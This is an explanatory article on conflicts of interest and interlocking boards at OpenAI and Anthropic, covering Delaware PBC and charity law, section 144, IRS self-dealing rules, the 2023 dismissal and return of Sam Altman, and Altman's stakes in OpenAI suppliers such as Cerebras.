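# Conflicts of interest and overlapping boards at AI companies with nonprofit or public-benefit structures

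## Nonprofit control, public benefit corporations and the kinds of board overlap

A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside returns to shareholders. xAI, which Elon Musk founded, and Inflection also began as PBCs, but with no separate body above them. At technology startups, venture capital investors usually take seats on the board, and the board answers to the stockholders, as *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes.

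Companies that chose nonprofit or public-benefit structures did so because they believed AI matters too much to be guided by commercial incentives alone. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that their legal forms have made little difference, because all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries*, a study of OpenAI by the law professors Aprill, Loui and Horwitz (2024), argues that unless directors carry out their duties, "even the most carefully thought-out structures are for naught". Directors may find those duties hard to carry out if they also help run the business the board supervises or own part of its supplier. Most of the law on such conflicts comes from Delaware, where both OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated.

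### What directors owe to a charity, a PBC and an ordinary company

A charity has no owners. It may earn a surplus, pay salaries and own businesses, but it cannot distribute profits to the people who run or fund it. Its property must permanently serve charitable purposes, so if it closes, whatever remains after it pays its debts must go to another charity or to government for public purposes. Its directors owe their duties to the organisation, in light of its charitable purpose.

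Unlike a nonprofit, a public benefit corporation has owners, who may take profits out of it. Delaware created the form in 2013. The law firm Weil, in *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or soon will be. Each company's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code's chapter on *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance that benefit, the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

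Suppose a company has an AI model ready to sell, but its testers want three more months to study a dangerous capability. The company must decide whether to wait, which would cost it $300 million in sales.

A director of an ordinary company can vote for a delay, but must connect it to the stockholders' long-run gain, for example by arguing that it will avoid a lawsuit or keep customers who would leave if the product embarrassed them. Under Delaware case law quoted in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), other people's interests count "only instrumentally". Courts seldom second-guess this kind of reasoning, so the director has a fair amount of discretion, but it does not cover a delay that protects only outsiders and will never bring the company a return.

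Even then, a PBC director can vote to wait, or can weigh the danger against the $300 million and vote to sell at once. Section 365 requires directors to balance the public benefit with the stockholders' interests, and it doesn't rank the public benefit higher.

A charity's director may value the $300 million only as a means to the charity's purpose, and must vote to wait if selling now would set that purpose back. But nearly everything an AI developer does requires money, so a director who sincerely wants AI to go well could conclude that the company must sell now to pay for safer models later. The stricter duty limits which reasons a director may consider, but it does not always determine how the director should vote.

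OpenAI Group, the PBC that runs OpenAI's business, departs from the standard balancing rule when its directors decide on safety and security. In October 2025, OpenAI made a set of commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their not opposing its restructuring. Under those commitments, the directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions, as the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain explains in its *Sept 2026 Update* (2026). They are therefore in the same position as the charity's director when deciding on the three-month delay, though the balancing rule still applies to decisions such as a merger or a price list.

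How closely a court would examine the balancing is still uncertain. The first written decision on PBC directors' duties in a change of control came on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes the facts. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash. Two lenders that already held 25.5% of its common stock offered a rescue deal. It let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, and so raise their stake to about 85%. The directors one lender had placed on the board recused themselves from the vote, and a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal reviewed and approved it. Other stockholders sued.

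In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule named after the 1986 *Revlon* case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule cannot bind PBC directors because they must also balance other interests. He then dismissed the suit under section 365(b), which says PBC directors satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve. The stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had challenged only its search for a better price. As Cooley points out, MPower therefore won without having to show that it had balanced competing interests. Cook left open whether courts may review a PBC board's balancing for reasonableness in later cases.

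Section 365(b) protects directors only if their decision is "disinterested", and section 365(c) makes that requirement easier to meet. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a PBC director a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would also do so in an ordinary company. A founder on the board with a fortune in shares can therefore choose between shareholders' returns and the public benefit and may still be protected. The statute gives members of the public no claim on the directors, and only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue over the balance.

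### Conflicts of interest and independence

A person has a conflict of interest when they must decide for one party but have a duty to another, or a personal stake, that could sway the decision. Someone can have a conflict without having done anything wrong. The law addresses these conflicts through the duty of loyalty, which Block, Maimone and Ross define in *Duty of Loyalty and the Evolution of the Scope of Judicial Review* as the obligation to act "with disinterested independence" and to keep personal financial interest out of business judgment.

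Conflicts of interest arise most clearly in related-party transactions, which are deals between an organisation and one of its directors, officers or large owners, or a company in which such a person has a stake. For example, a company might buy computer chips from a firm that its chief executive partly owns. The price may be good, but the chief executive should seek a low price for the buyer while profiting from a high one as an owner of the seller.

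Recusal, in which a conflicted director stays out of the discussion and the vote, works fairly well in a case like this because colleagues without a stake can decide, as they did at MPower. It works badly when the conflict affects most of the board's work, and it fails when every director has the same conflict, because nobody is left to vote.

An independent director has no job at the company and no tie likely to affect their judgment. Who decides which ties matter, and by what test, varies from case to case. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the annual filing of the charity that is now the OpenAI Foundation, lists nine voting directors and counts eight as independent. The eight directors other than Sam Altman, the chief executive, each received between $53,494 and $143,702 that year, all of it from related organisations rather than the charity. They can still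 count as independent because the tax test disregards reasonable pay for board service. Under a stricter test, it might matter that directors draw their fees from the group of companies they supervise.

### Three kinds of interlock

A person who holds board or executive posts at two organisations creates an interlock between them. The harm depends on the relationship between the organisations.

When one organisation controls the other, board overlap can weaken supervision. The controlling body exists to check the business, but a dual director, who sits on both boards, is checking decisions that he or she has already taken part in. A dual director also knows what is going on in the business and can help carry out the parent board's wishes there. But if the boards are nearly identical, the second one adds little oversight. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation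 Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports this complaint about OpenAI, quoting a critic who finds it hard to see how "essentially the same board" can pursue a charitable mission and maximise profits for a commercial company.

An interlock with a business partner can distort the terms of deals between the two companies. A director who also serves a supplier, customer or investor owes a duty to both sides, and a price or licence can favour one company at the expense of the other and whoever depends on it. Disclosure and recusal suit this problem because the remaining directors still want a good deal for their own company.

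When competitors share a director, both companies may gain while their customers lose out, because the director can pass one company's plans to the other or soften their rivalry. Neither board has a reason to object, so internal approval doesn't protect customers. US antitrust law bans many interlocks of this kind outright.

### Directors of both parent and subsidiary

Delaware does not forbid dual directors. The state's Court of Chancery held in *Levien v. Sinclair Oil Corporation* (1969) that a person may sit on the boards of both a parent company and its subsidiary, and owes "the same duty of good management to both". The leading case on the consequences of this dual duty is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983).

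Signal, a conglomerate, had bought 50.5% of UOP at $21 a share. It chose six of UOP's thirteen directors, according to CaseBriefsCo's *Weinberger v. Uop, Inc*, and five of those six were Signal directors or employees, according to Quimbee's *Weinberger v. UOP, Inc*. Signal later had surplus cash and considered buying the rest of UOP. Two Signal officers who were also UOP directors, Charles Arledge and Andrew Chitiea, studied the purchase using UOP's own information and concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. UOP's outside directors never saw the study, and the minority stockholders got $21. The $3 difference came to about $17 million on roughly 5.7 million shares.

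The court held that a director of both companies owes each of them undiluted loyalty. Arledge and Chitiea could not use what they knew for Signal's benefit while withholding it from UOP, so those who stood on both sides of the merger had to prove that their dealing and the price were entirely fair. The judges added that the result might have been different if UOP's outside directors had formed an independent committee to negotiate with Signal. The same court returned to *Weinberger* in the Macmillan takeover case (reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare). It applied a test of "intrinsic fairness" to a board on which some directors had divided loyalties and the supposedly independent ones had exercised no serious oversight.

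The problem mostly disappears when the parent owns all of the subsidiary. The subsidiary then has no other stockholders to cheat, and its directors should normally do whatever is good for the parent. According to CaseBriefsCo's *Anadarko Petroleum Corporation v. Panhandle Eastern Corporation*, Anadarko, the former subsidiary in that 1988 case, itself accepted that a parent owes no fiduciary duty to a company it wholly owns. Anadarko's board had approved contracts with Panhandle by three votes to two when Panhandle was about to distribute Anadarko's shares to its own stockholders. A new board later tried to cancel the contracts as unfair. The Delaware Supreme Court sided with Panhandle because, until the shares changed hands, Anadarko's directors had to look after only the parent and its stockholders.

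OpenAI Group has outside investors, so it does not fit the easy case of the wholly owned subsidiary. *Weinberger* does not fit exactly either, because Signal and UOP both wanted money and the dispute was over how to divide it. When the parent is a charity, a director who sits on both boards must be loyal to a public purpose on one and balance interests that include investors' returns on the other. These duties can differ even when the organisations are not considering a deal with each other.

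### How conflicted deals stand under section 144

Courts in the nineteenth century treated a company's deal with its own director as automatically open to cancellation. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 144* explains that section 144 of Delaware's corporation law long did little more than remove that rule. Judges still decided whether the directors had breached their duties. The Delaware State Senate's *Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) amended the section so that it now "shields directors, officers, and controlling stockholders from fiduciary liability" if the company follows one of its procedures, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity* (2025). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendment, including its application to past deals, in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on February 27, 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments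 to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

For a deal with a director or officer, any one of these is enough:

- The board or a committee learns the material facts, and a majority of its disinterested directors approve in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve the deal or recommend it.
- The disinterested stockholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
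- The deal is fair to the corporation and its stockholders.

A deal with a controlling stockholder must either be fair or be approved by a committee with power to negotiate and reject it, or by a vote of the disinterested stockholders. If the controller is buying everyone else out, as Signal did, the deal needs both approvals unless it is fair. Anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board counts as a controlling stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation has that right over OpenAI Group, so deals between the two seem to fall under these rules.

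A director is disinterested if he or she is not a party to the deal and has no interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair objectivity. The board makes that finding about its own members when it forms a committee. Under the amended section, being nominated or elected by an interested person is not by itself evidence that a director is not disinterested. A Foundation appointee with no other tie to the Foundation could therefore judge a deal between the Foundation and OpenAI Group. It would be harder to find a director who sits on both boards disinterested, because he or she also owes loyalty to the Foundation.

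Stockholders can still sue over a deal that violates the company's charter or bylaws, or an agreement with a governmental authority. That last ground could matter at OpenAI because of the attorneys general's conditions. The larger limit is that Section 144 is about fairness to the corporation and its stockholders, so a deal can meet its test without advancing the company's public purpose.

### Tax rules on insiders who profit from a charity

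Federal tax law imposes additional rules on charities, and these are stricter for private foundations than for public charities. The two types differ mainly in where their money comes from. A public charity typically gets it from many donors or from government, while a private foundation typically gets it from one person, family or company.

An insider may do business with a public charity at a fair price. If the insider receives more than they give, the difference is an excess benefit. Under section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, the insider must repay the excess and owes a tax of 25% of it, which rises to 200% if the insider does not correct the deal in time. Managers who knowingly approved the deal also owe a tax.

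Section 4941 imposes a near-total ban on self-dealing by private foundations. It bans most sales, loans and leases between a foundation and its insiders, even when the price is fair or favours the foundation, but allows reasonable pay for necessary personal services. Private foundations must also pay out about 5% of their assets each year. A foundation and its insiders together may generally hold no more than 20% of a business's voting stock, according to a summary of IRS guidance on the Longterm Wiki. Jones's *Enterprise Foundations* cites the tax on excess business holdings in explaining why charities that own companies are more common in Europe than in the United States.

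The OpenAI Foundation, despite its name, is a public charity. It qualified in its 2024 return by showing that gifts made up $7.7 million of its $8.9 million in support over five years, or 86.75%, against a minimum of one third. The calculation counts income, not assets, so it excludes the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Dividends from that stake would lower the percentage, but gains from selling shares would not. The figures predate the October 2025 restructuring, but Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the Foundation still qualifies.

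The Foundation is therefore not subject to the 20% limit, which would have put its control of OpenAI Group in doubt, and its insiders may do business with it at a fair price. In its 2024 tax return, it reported no excess benefits and no business dealings with insiders. The question about insiders' companies covers only those in which they hold more than 35%, so the return could omit a director's smaller stake in a firm that does business with OpenAI.

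## OpenAI's board from its founding to the dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity with two directors, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who co-chaired the board. It intended to publish its research for anyone to use, and it had no investors or subsidiary. Musk also ran Tesla, which was developing AI too. That mattered little while OpenAI was a small research group, but its leaders soon found they needed far more computing power than donations could buy. In early 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", as Fan and Nguyen recount.

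OpenAI's other leaders refused. Musk left the board that February, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla, according to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026). The conflict was real, but there had also been a fight over control. In May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Musk lost, Altman testified that Musk had pressed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports both this testimony and Musk's account that he was defending OpenAI's safety mission.

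### The 2019 structure and its voting rule

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a new company, OpenAI LP, to raise the money (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but the charity's board controlled it, and everyone with a stake signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if that cost them their whole investment. OpenAI also capped their returns, for first-round investors at 100 times what they put in, so $10 million could return at most $1 billion. Anything beyond the cap belonged to the charity. Weiss (2026) argues that such caps often fail when shareholders have strategic aims or can benefit indirectly. Microsoft, which became the largest investor, could benefit indirectly by selling cloud computing to OpenAI and licensing its models.

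Only a minority of the directors could hold stakes in the company at one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the charity's mission, including any decision to pay out profits.

The board had eight members when the announcement appeared: three employees (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and five non-employees (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Tasha McCauley). Only directors without stakes could have voted on, for example, whether to pay investors with money that could have funded safety research. The rule was a standing recusal for a whole class of decisions, but its published wording did not say who would judge whether a decision belonged to that class.

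Fortune (2023) later reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. The 2019 rule was looser, and Sutskever owned shares throughout his last years on the board. OpenAI disclosed in the announcement that Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors, though a foundation's stake may not count as a director's own.

The larger gap was that the rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's own company, so a director could run a competitor, invest in OpenAI's customers or be married to a rival's founder and still vote on everything.

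### Directors with ties elsewhere

Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that gave OpenAI $30 million in March 2017, and he joined the board in connection with the grant. Open Philanthropy published a list of relationships between the two organisations alongside the grant. In late 2020, Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, and her brother Dario left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with other former employees. Anthropic announced its first $124 million of funding in May 2021. Karnofsky resigned that autumn, citing a potential conflict. By Fan and Nguyen's dates, he had remained a director for some months while his wife was building a competitor.

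Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, was a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock. Companies in Greylock's portfolio may already have been using OpenAI's software, which would have given him an interest on both sides of decisions about prices and access. He left OpenAI's board in March 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with his investments. By then he had also co-founded Inflection, a rival AI developer.

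Musk's resignation ended his own conflict of interest, but he still had a connection to the board through Zilis, an executive at his brain-implant company, Neuralink. OpenAI listed her as a director in the same 2019 announcement that described Musk as "not formally involved" with the new company, and it did not mention her link to him. The charity's tax return for that year omitted her and listed another director, Sue Yoon, who was not in the announcement. Zilis had children with Musk, which became public in 2022 while she was still on the board. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman* describes their relationship as close and complicated. She left the board in March 2023, the year Musk founded xAI.

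D'Angelo joined the board in 2018 and is the chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site that later launched the chatbot platform Poe. Fan and Nguyen call Poe a competitor of OpenAI, while D'Angelo has described the two as closer to collaborators. Both descriptions are partly right, because Poe competes with ChatGPT for users but also offers them OpenAI's models. D'Angelo stayed on the board despite this tie.

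Helen Toner, a Georgetown University researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in September 2021. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever recalled that he found the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point told Altman he supported her removal. Her position was awkward because researchers owe readers their frank judgment and companies usually expect directors to keep criticism private. But Toner's duty was to a charity whose purpose was safe and beneficial AI, and public criticism of its subsidiary could serve that purpose.

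Fan and Nguyen also count effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose members have long worried about AI, as a source of conflict for Karnofsky, Toner and McCauley. This stretches the term too far, because a conflict of interest requires a personal stake, like the one Karnofsky's marriage gave him in a rival, or a duty to someone else. A conviction about AI risk is neither, and a charity founded to make AI safe would be expected to choose directors with that conviction. The better objection is that directors who share views and a social circle may fail to challenge one another.

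Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July 2023 to run for president. His departure and those of Hoffman and Zilis cut the board from nine members to six, and nobody replaced them. Three of the remaining six were company executives. Sutskever testified that he had been considering removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The resignations, at least one of them over a conflict of interest, created that majority.

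### The directors' case against Altman

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took his concerns about Altman to Toner in 2023. Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley, the three directors who did not work at the company, asked him for supporting evidence after he had talked with them. He sent them a 52-page memo in which he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He used a disappearing email and did not send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

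Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated, without checking, her second-hand claim that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator he used to run. The memo named people the directors might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not interview them and knew of no director who had. In his deposition he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

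The 2026 trial produced stronger evidence than the memo had for one allegation, which concerned GPT-4 Turbo and an internal board that reviewed new models before release. Sutskever admitted that he had no first-hand knowledge of whether the model went through that review. Murati testified from her own experience that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip it. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Altman rejected the assessments of the four former colleagues who testified that he had misled people, The Mendocino Voice reports.

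McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could resist investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra's report of her deposition. Toner told the court that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and that this did not surprise her. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) courtroom notes, she also described Altman as "not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, have defended Altman and said they found him highly forthcoming. They pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

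The directors' complaints about candour also covered the OpenAI Startup Fund, which OpenAI set up in 2021 to invest in young AI companies. The fund raised its money from outside investors, including Microsoft. By 2023 it had $175 million in commitments and held assets worth $325 million. Altman controlled the general partner, the entity that runs a fund and chooses its investments. Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had presented himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI without telling the board that he owned the fund.

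Altman's defence is that he held the position temporarily and never received any money from the fund. According to Lopatto (2026), he testified that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that giving the position to anyone else would have had adverse consequences. Fan and Nguyen cite reporting that he had no personal investment in the fund.

Even on that account, Altman had a conflict. As OpenAI's chief executive, he could decide which startups got early access to its technology, and as head of the fund, he had a duty to investors who would profit if the fund's startups got it first. If his dismissal had lasted, he would also have left with legal control of a fund that carried OpenAI's name. The 2019 voting rule did not apply because the fund was not a stake in OpenAI LP. Altman gave up control of the fund around the end of March 2024.

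### Five days in November 2023

D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Sutskever dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. They also removed Brockman from the board, which he had chaired, and he resigned from the company the same day. The one reason they gave in their public statement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Fortune (2026), Toner later testified that there was no single cause and that the directors had discussed "a pattern of behavior" among themselves.

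Sutskever gave the three outside directors the fourth vote they needed for a majority on the six-member board. He owned about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to TechYes (2026). If the directors had treated the dismissal as a decision that set investors' interests against the mission, the 2019 rule would have disqualified both him and Brockman, another shareholder. The three outside directors would then have had a majority over Altman, so the result would have been the same. Sutskever also voted against his apparent financial interest, since the dismissal put the value of his shares at risk. He testified that he was not worried about losing them.

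Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors and called the affair "amateur city", as Courthouse News reports. He feared that OpenAI's staff would leave all at once, and did not want Altman and Brockman to start a new company or join Google or xAI. Microsoft soon had a plan to hire OpenAI's executives and much of its staff, according to American Bazaar, and on Monday it announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab at Microsoft. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, Law360's *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* reports, but the job offers put pressure on the board by making the employees' threat to leave believable.

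On the same Monday, nearly 670 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Many had money at stake in the company's survival, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares. The sale closed in early 2024 and valued the company at about $80 billion. Some had other reasons. According to a report carried by SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety.

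In a meeting during those days, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner answered that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible as a statement of a charity's legal purpose, since a charity need not preserve a subsidiary if doing so harms its cause. Sutskever thought she was wrong in the circumstances, and he signed the letter.

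That weekend the directors also spoke with Dario and Daniela Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. Sutskever testified that he opposed the idea while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Marketing AI Institute reports that Toner publicly disputed this and denied having arranged the call. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. OpenAI had said in 2019 that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a competitive race, so discussing a merger was consistent with its mission. But the talks came weeks after Toner's article praising Anthropic, which made it easier to question the directors' loyalty.

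Late on Tuesday, November 21, OpenAI announced a settlement under which Altman would return as chief executive and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. The employees' letter had proposed Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as new independent directors. Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair of a board that also included Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo. The company's staff had thus helped choose the chair of the nonprofit that supervised it. The old directors won some concessions, which Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* counts as a partial success. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and the new directors agreed to commission an independent investigation.

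### The WilmerHale review and the new conflict policy

Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. The firm's lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published on March 8, 2024, WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board led to the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

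According to the summary, the old directors also had not acted out of concern about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the pace of its work, its finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. This list did not contradict the old directors, because it left out their stated complaint, which was about Altman's candour towards them. Some readers nevertheless took it as clearing him. Fortune (2024) noted that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

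The review came from a board created by the deal that brought Altman back, which gave its members a reason to want the matter closed. Sutskever said he knew of nothing that cast doubt on the independence of Taylor or Summers, and he had little reason to protect them. On the day the summary appeared, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and returned him to his board seat. It also added three outside directors, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo.

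OpenAI announced four governance changes at the same time: new guidelines for the board, a stronger conflict of interest policy, a whistleblower hotline and new board committees, including one on mission and strategy. The announcement did not give the conflict policy's new terms, so outsiders could not tell whether the policy now covered a director's competing business or a chief executive's control of an affiliated fund.

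### Lack of power or poor conduct

The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and even the review commissioned by their successors confirmed it. One explanation for their defeat is that this right gave them little power in practice. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Artificial Intelligence* argues that "superstakeholders", people and companies with large stakes in a startup's future profits, push OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit whatever their formal structures. OpenAI's employees could leave together, and Microsoft could hire them. The charity would then have controlled a company with few staff while the same researchers did similar work for an ordinary corporation, so even a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have preferred to reinstate Altman.

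The other explanation is that the directors brought the defeat on themselves. They checked too little of their evidence and gave Microsoft, their most important partner, no warning. Sutskever did not expect the employees to feel strongly either way. The board went through two interim chief executives in three days, first Murati and then Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. Above all, it never explained itself. Platformer wrote that "their silence doomed them", and Nadella's testimony supports this, because he asked for reasons and did not get them.

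Murati and Sutskever are the best evidence on whether an explanation would have been enough. They knew more about the case against Altman than almost anyone else, yet both ended up supporting his return. Sutskever said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, 2026, in Chinese). Toner thinks Murati was waiting to see which side would win without realising that she could decide the outcome. If Toner is right, the board might have held on to more of the staff by securing Murati's public support before the vote.

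Better preparation could therefore have improved the directors' chances, and perhaps the terms they settled for. But they would still have depended just as much on the staff and Microsoft. The two best-informed insiders gave way, which suggests that this dependence mattered more than preparation. The 2019 rule could stop a director with shares from voting on a payout, but it did not limit the pressure that employees and investors could put on the board to reverse its decision.

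## Personal stakes of OpenAI's leaders in its business partners

OpenAI's 2019 voting rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's own company, in which Sam Altman holds no direct stake. He confirmed in court in May 2026 that he has an indirect interest in it through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most of his wealth is in other companies. Fortune (2024) cited an estimate that he had holdings in more than 400, worth over $2.8 billion. Some of these companies do business with OpenAI, and a contract with it can raise their value.

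Suppose a chief executive owns 5% of an AI developer and 30% of one of its suppliers, and the developer overpays the supplier by $100 million. The executive loses about $5 million on the developer's shares and gains about $30 million on the supplier's. An executive with no shares in the developer would gain the same $30 million and lose nothing. Having no equity in OpenAI removes the temptation to put its profits ahead of its mission, but also the personal loss that might discourage a bad deal.

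An executive with a stake in a supplier can profit from a deal even if the price is fair, because a young company with one very large customer can raise money more easily and at a higher valuation. The executive therefore still has a reason to prefer that supplier to a better one.

### What the court filings disclosed

On May 12, 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo showed the court a list of nine companies that had done business with OpenAI and in which Altman had invested. His holdings were listed as worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The three largest add up to about $2.6 billion.

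| Company | Altman's stake | Deal with OpenAI | Date | Altman's reported account of his role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreement on future electricity, then talks on a larger deal | 2024; talks in 2026 | "Recused from it on both sides" in 2024 |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Commercial dealings | Not reported | None reported |
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Partnership | Not reported | None reported |
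| Cerebras (AI chips) | $3.2 million | Computing capacity, more than $20 billion | December 2025 | None reported |
| Reddit (social media) | Sold by the end of 2025; over $600 million at its 2024 listing | Content partnership | May 2024 | Took part in talks; the board was to approve final terms |

The other four companies were Lattice (staff management software), Humane (devices), Software Applications (AI software), and Formation Bio (drug development).

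The jury never decided whether any of these deals was improper. It found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

### The Cerebras contract

Cerebras makes very large chips that run AI models quickly. Its 2025 revenue was nearly $510 million, according to Axios' *Inside Cerebras' IPO filing* (2026), and 86% of it came from two customers in the United Arab Emirates. In December 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. The companies announced the deal in January, valued at more than $10 billion. By April the commitment had doubled to more than $20 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to Pay Startup Cerebras $20 Billion for Chips, Stake* (2026).

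The prospectus for Cerebras's May 2026 stock market listing sets out the other terms. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest. In return for its business, OpenAI received the right to buy up to 33.4 million non-voting Cerebras shares for a thousandth of a cent each. It earned about 4.5 million of them by making the loan. Another 5.6 million become available once Cerebras is worth more than $40 billion or OpenAI has made certain payments, and the rest follow as Cerebras delivers capacity. OpenAI gets all of them only if it expands its purchases to 2 gigawatts. At the listing price of $185, all 33.4 million shares would be worth about $6.2 billion.

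Altman owned around 89,000 Cerebras shares and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, about 78,000, according to Newcomer. The court's list put Altman's stake at $3.2 million, or about $36 a share, which is what investors paid in September 2025, before Cerebras signed with OpenAI. Investors paid $89 a share in a funding round that began in January 2026. When the first day of trading ended, two days after Altman testified, his stake was worth roughly $27.6 million and Brockman's $24 million.

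The rise cannot be due to OpenAI's contract alone, since Cerebras also reached a deal with Amazon in March. But Cerebras told investors it expected a substantial part of its revenue over the next several years to come from OpenAI.

Cerebras's website lists the OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo as an investor, along with Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to a news report carried by ArcaMax. The size of D'Angelo's stake is not public. Cerebras's prospectus names individual shareholders only if they are Cerebras directors or senior executives or own more than 5%, so it lists none of the four. EyesOnOpenAI, a group critical of the company, called these holdings "evidence of self-dealing" in a letter to California's attorney general.

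The known terms are some evidence that OpenAI did not get a bad deal. Amazon received the right to buy only 2.7 million Cerebras shares, at $100 each, while OpenAI can get 12 times as many for almost nothing. The comparison is not conclusive, because OpenAI committed to buy far more from Cerebras, which could have made up for the nearly free shares by charging more for computing. Cerebras said it believed the terms were comparable to those of a deal between unconnected parties, but this is the seller's opinion.

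Altman also had little to gain from OpenAI paying Cerebras a high price. He owned about 0.05% of Cerebras, so if OpenAI had overpaid by $1 billion, his shares would have gained roughly $500,000. His stake gave him more reason to want a contract with Cerebras at all, because the contract helped multiply the value of his shares, though even that gain was small compared with his other holdings.

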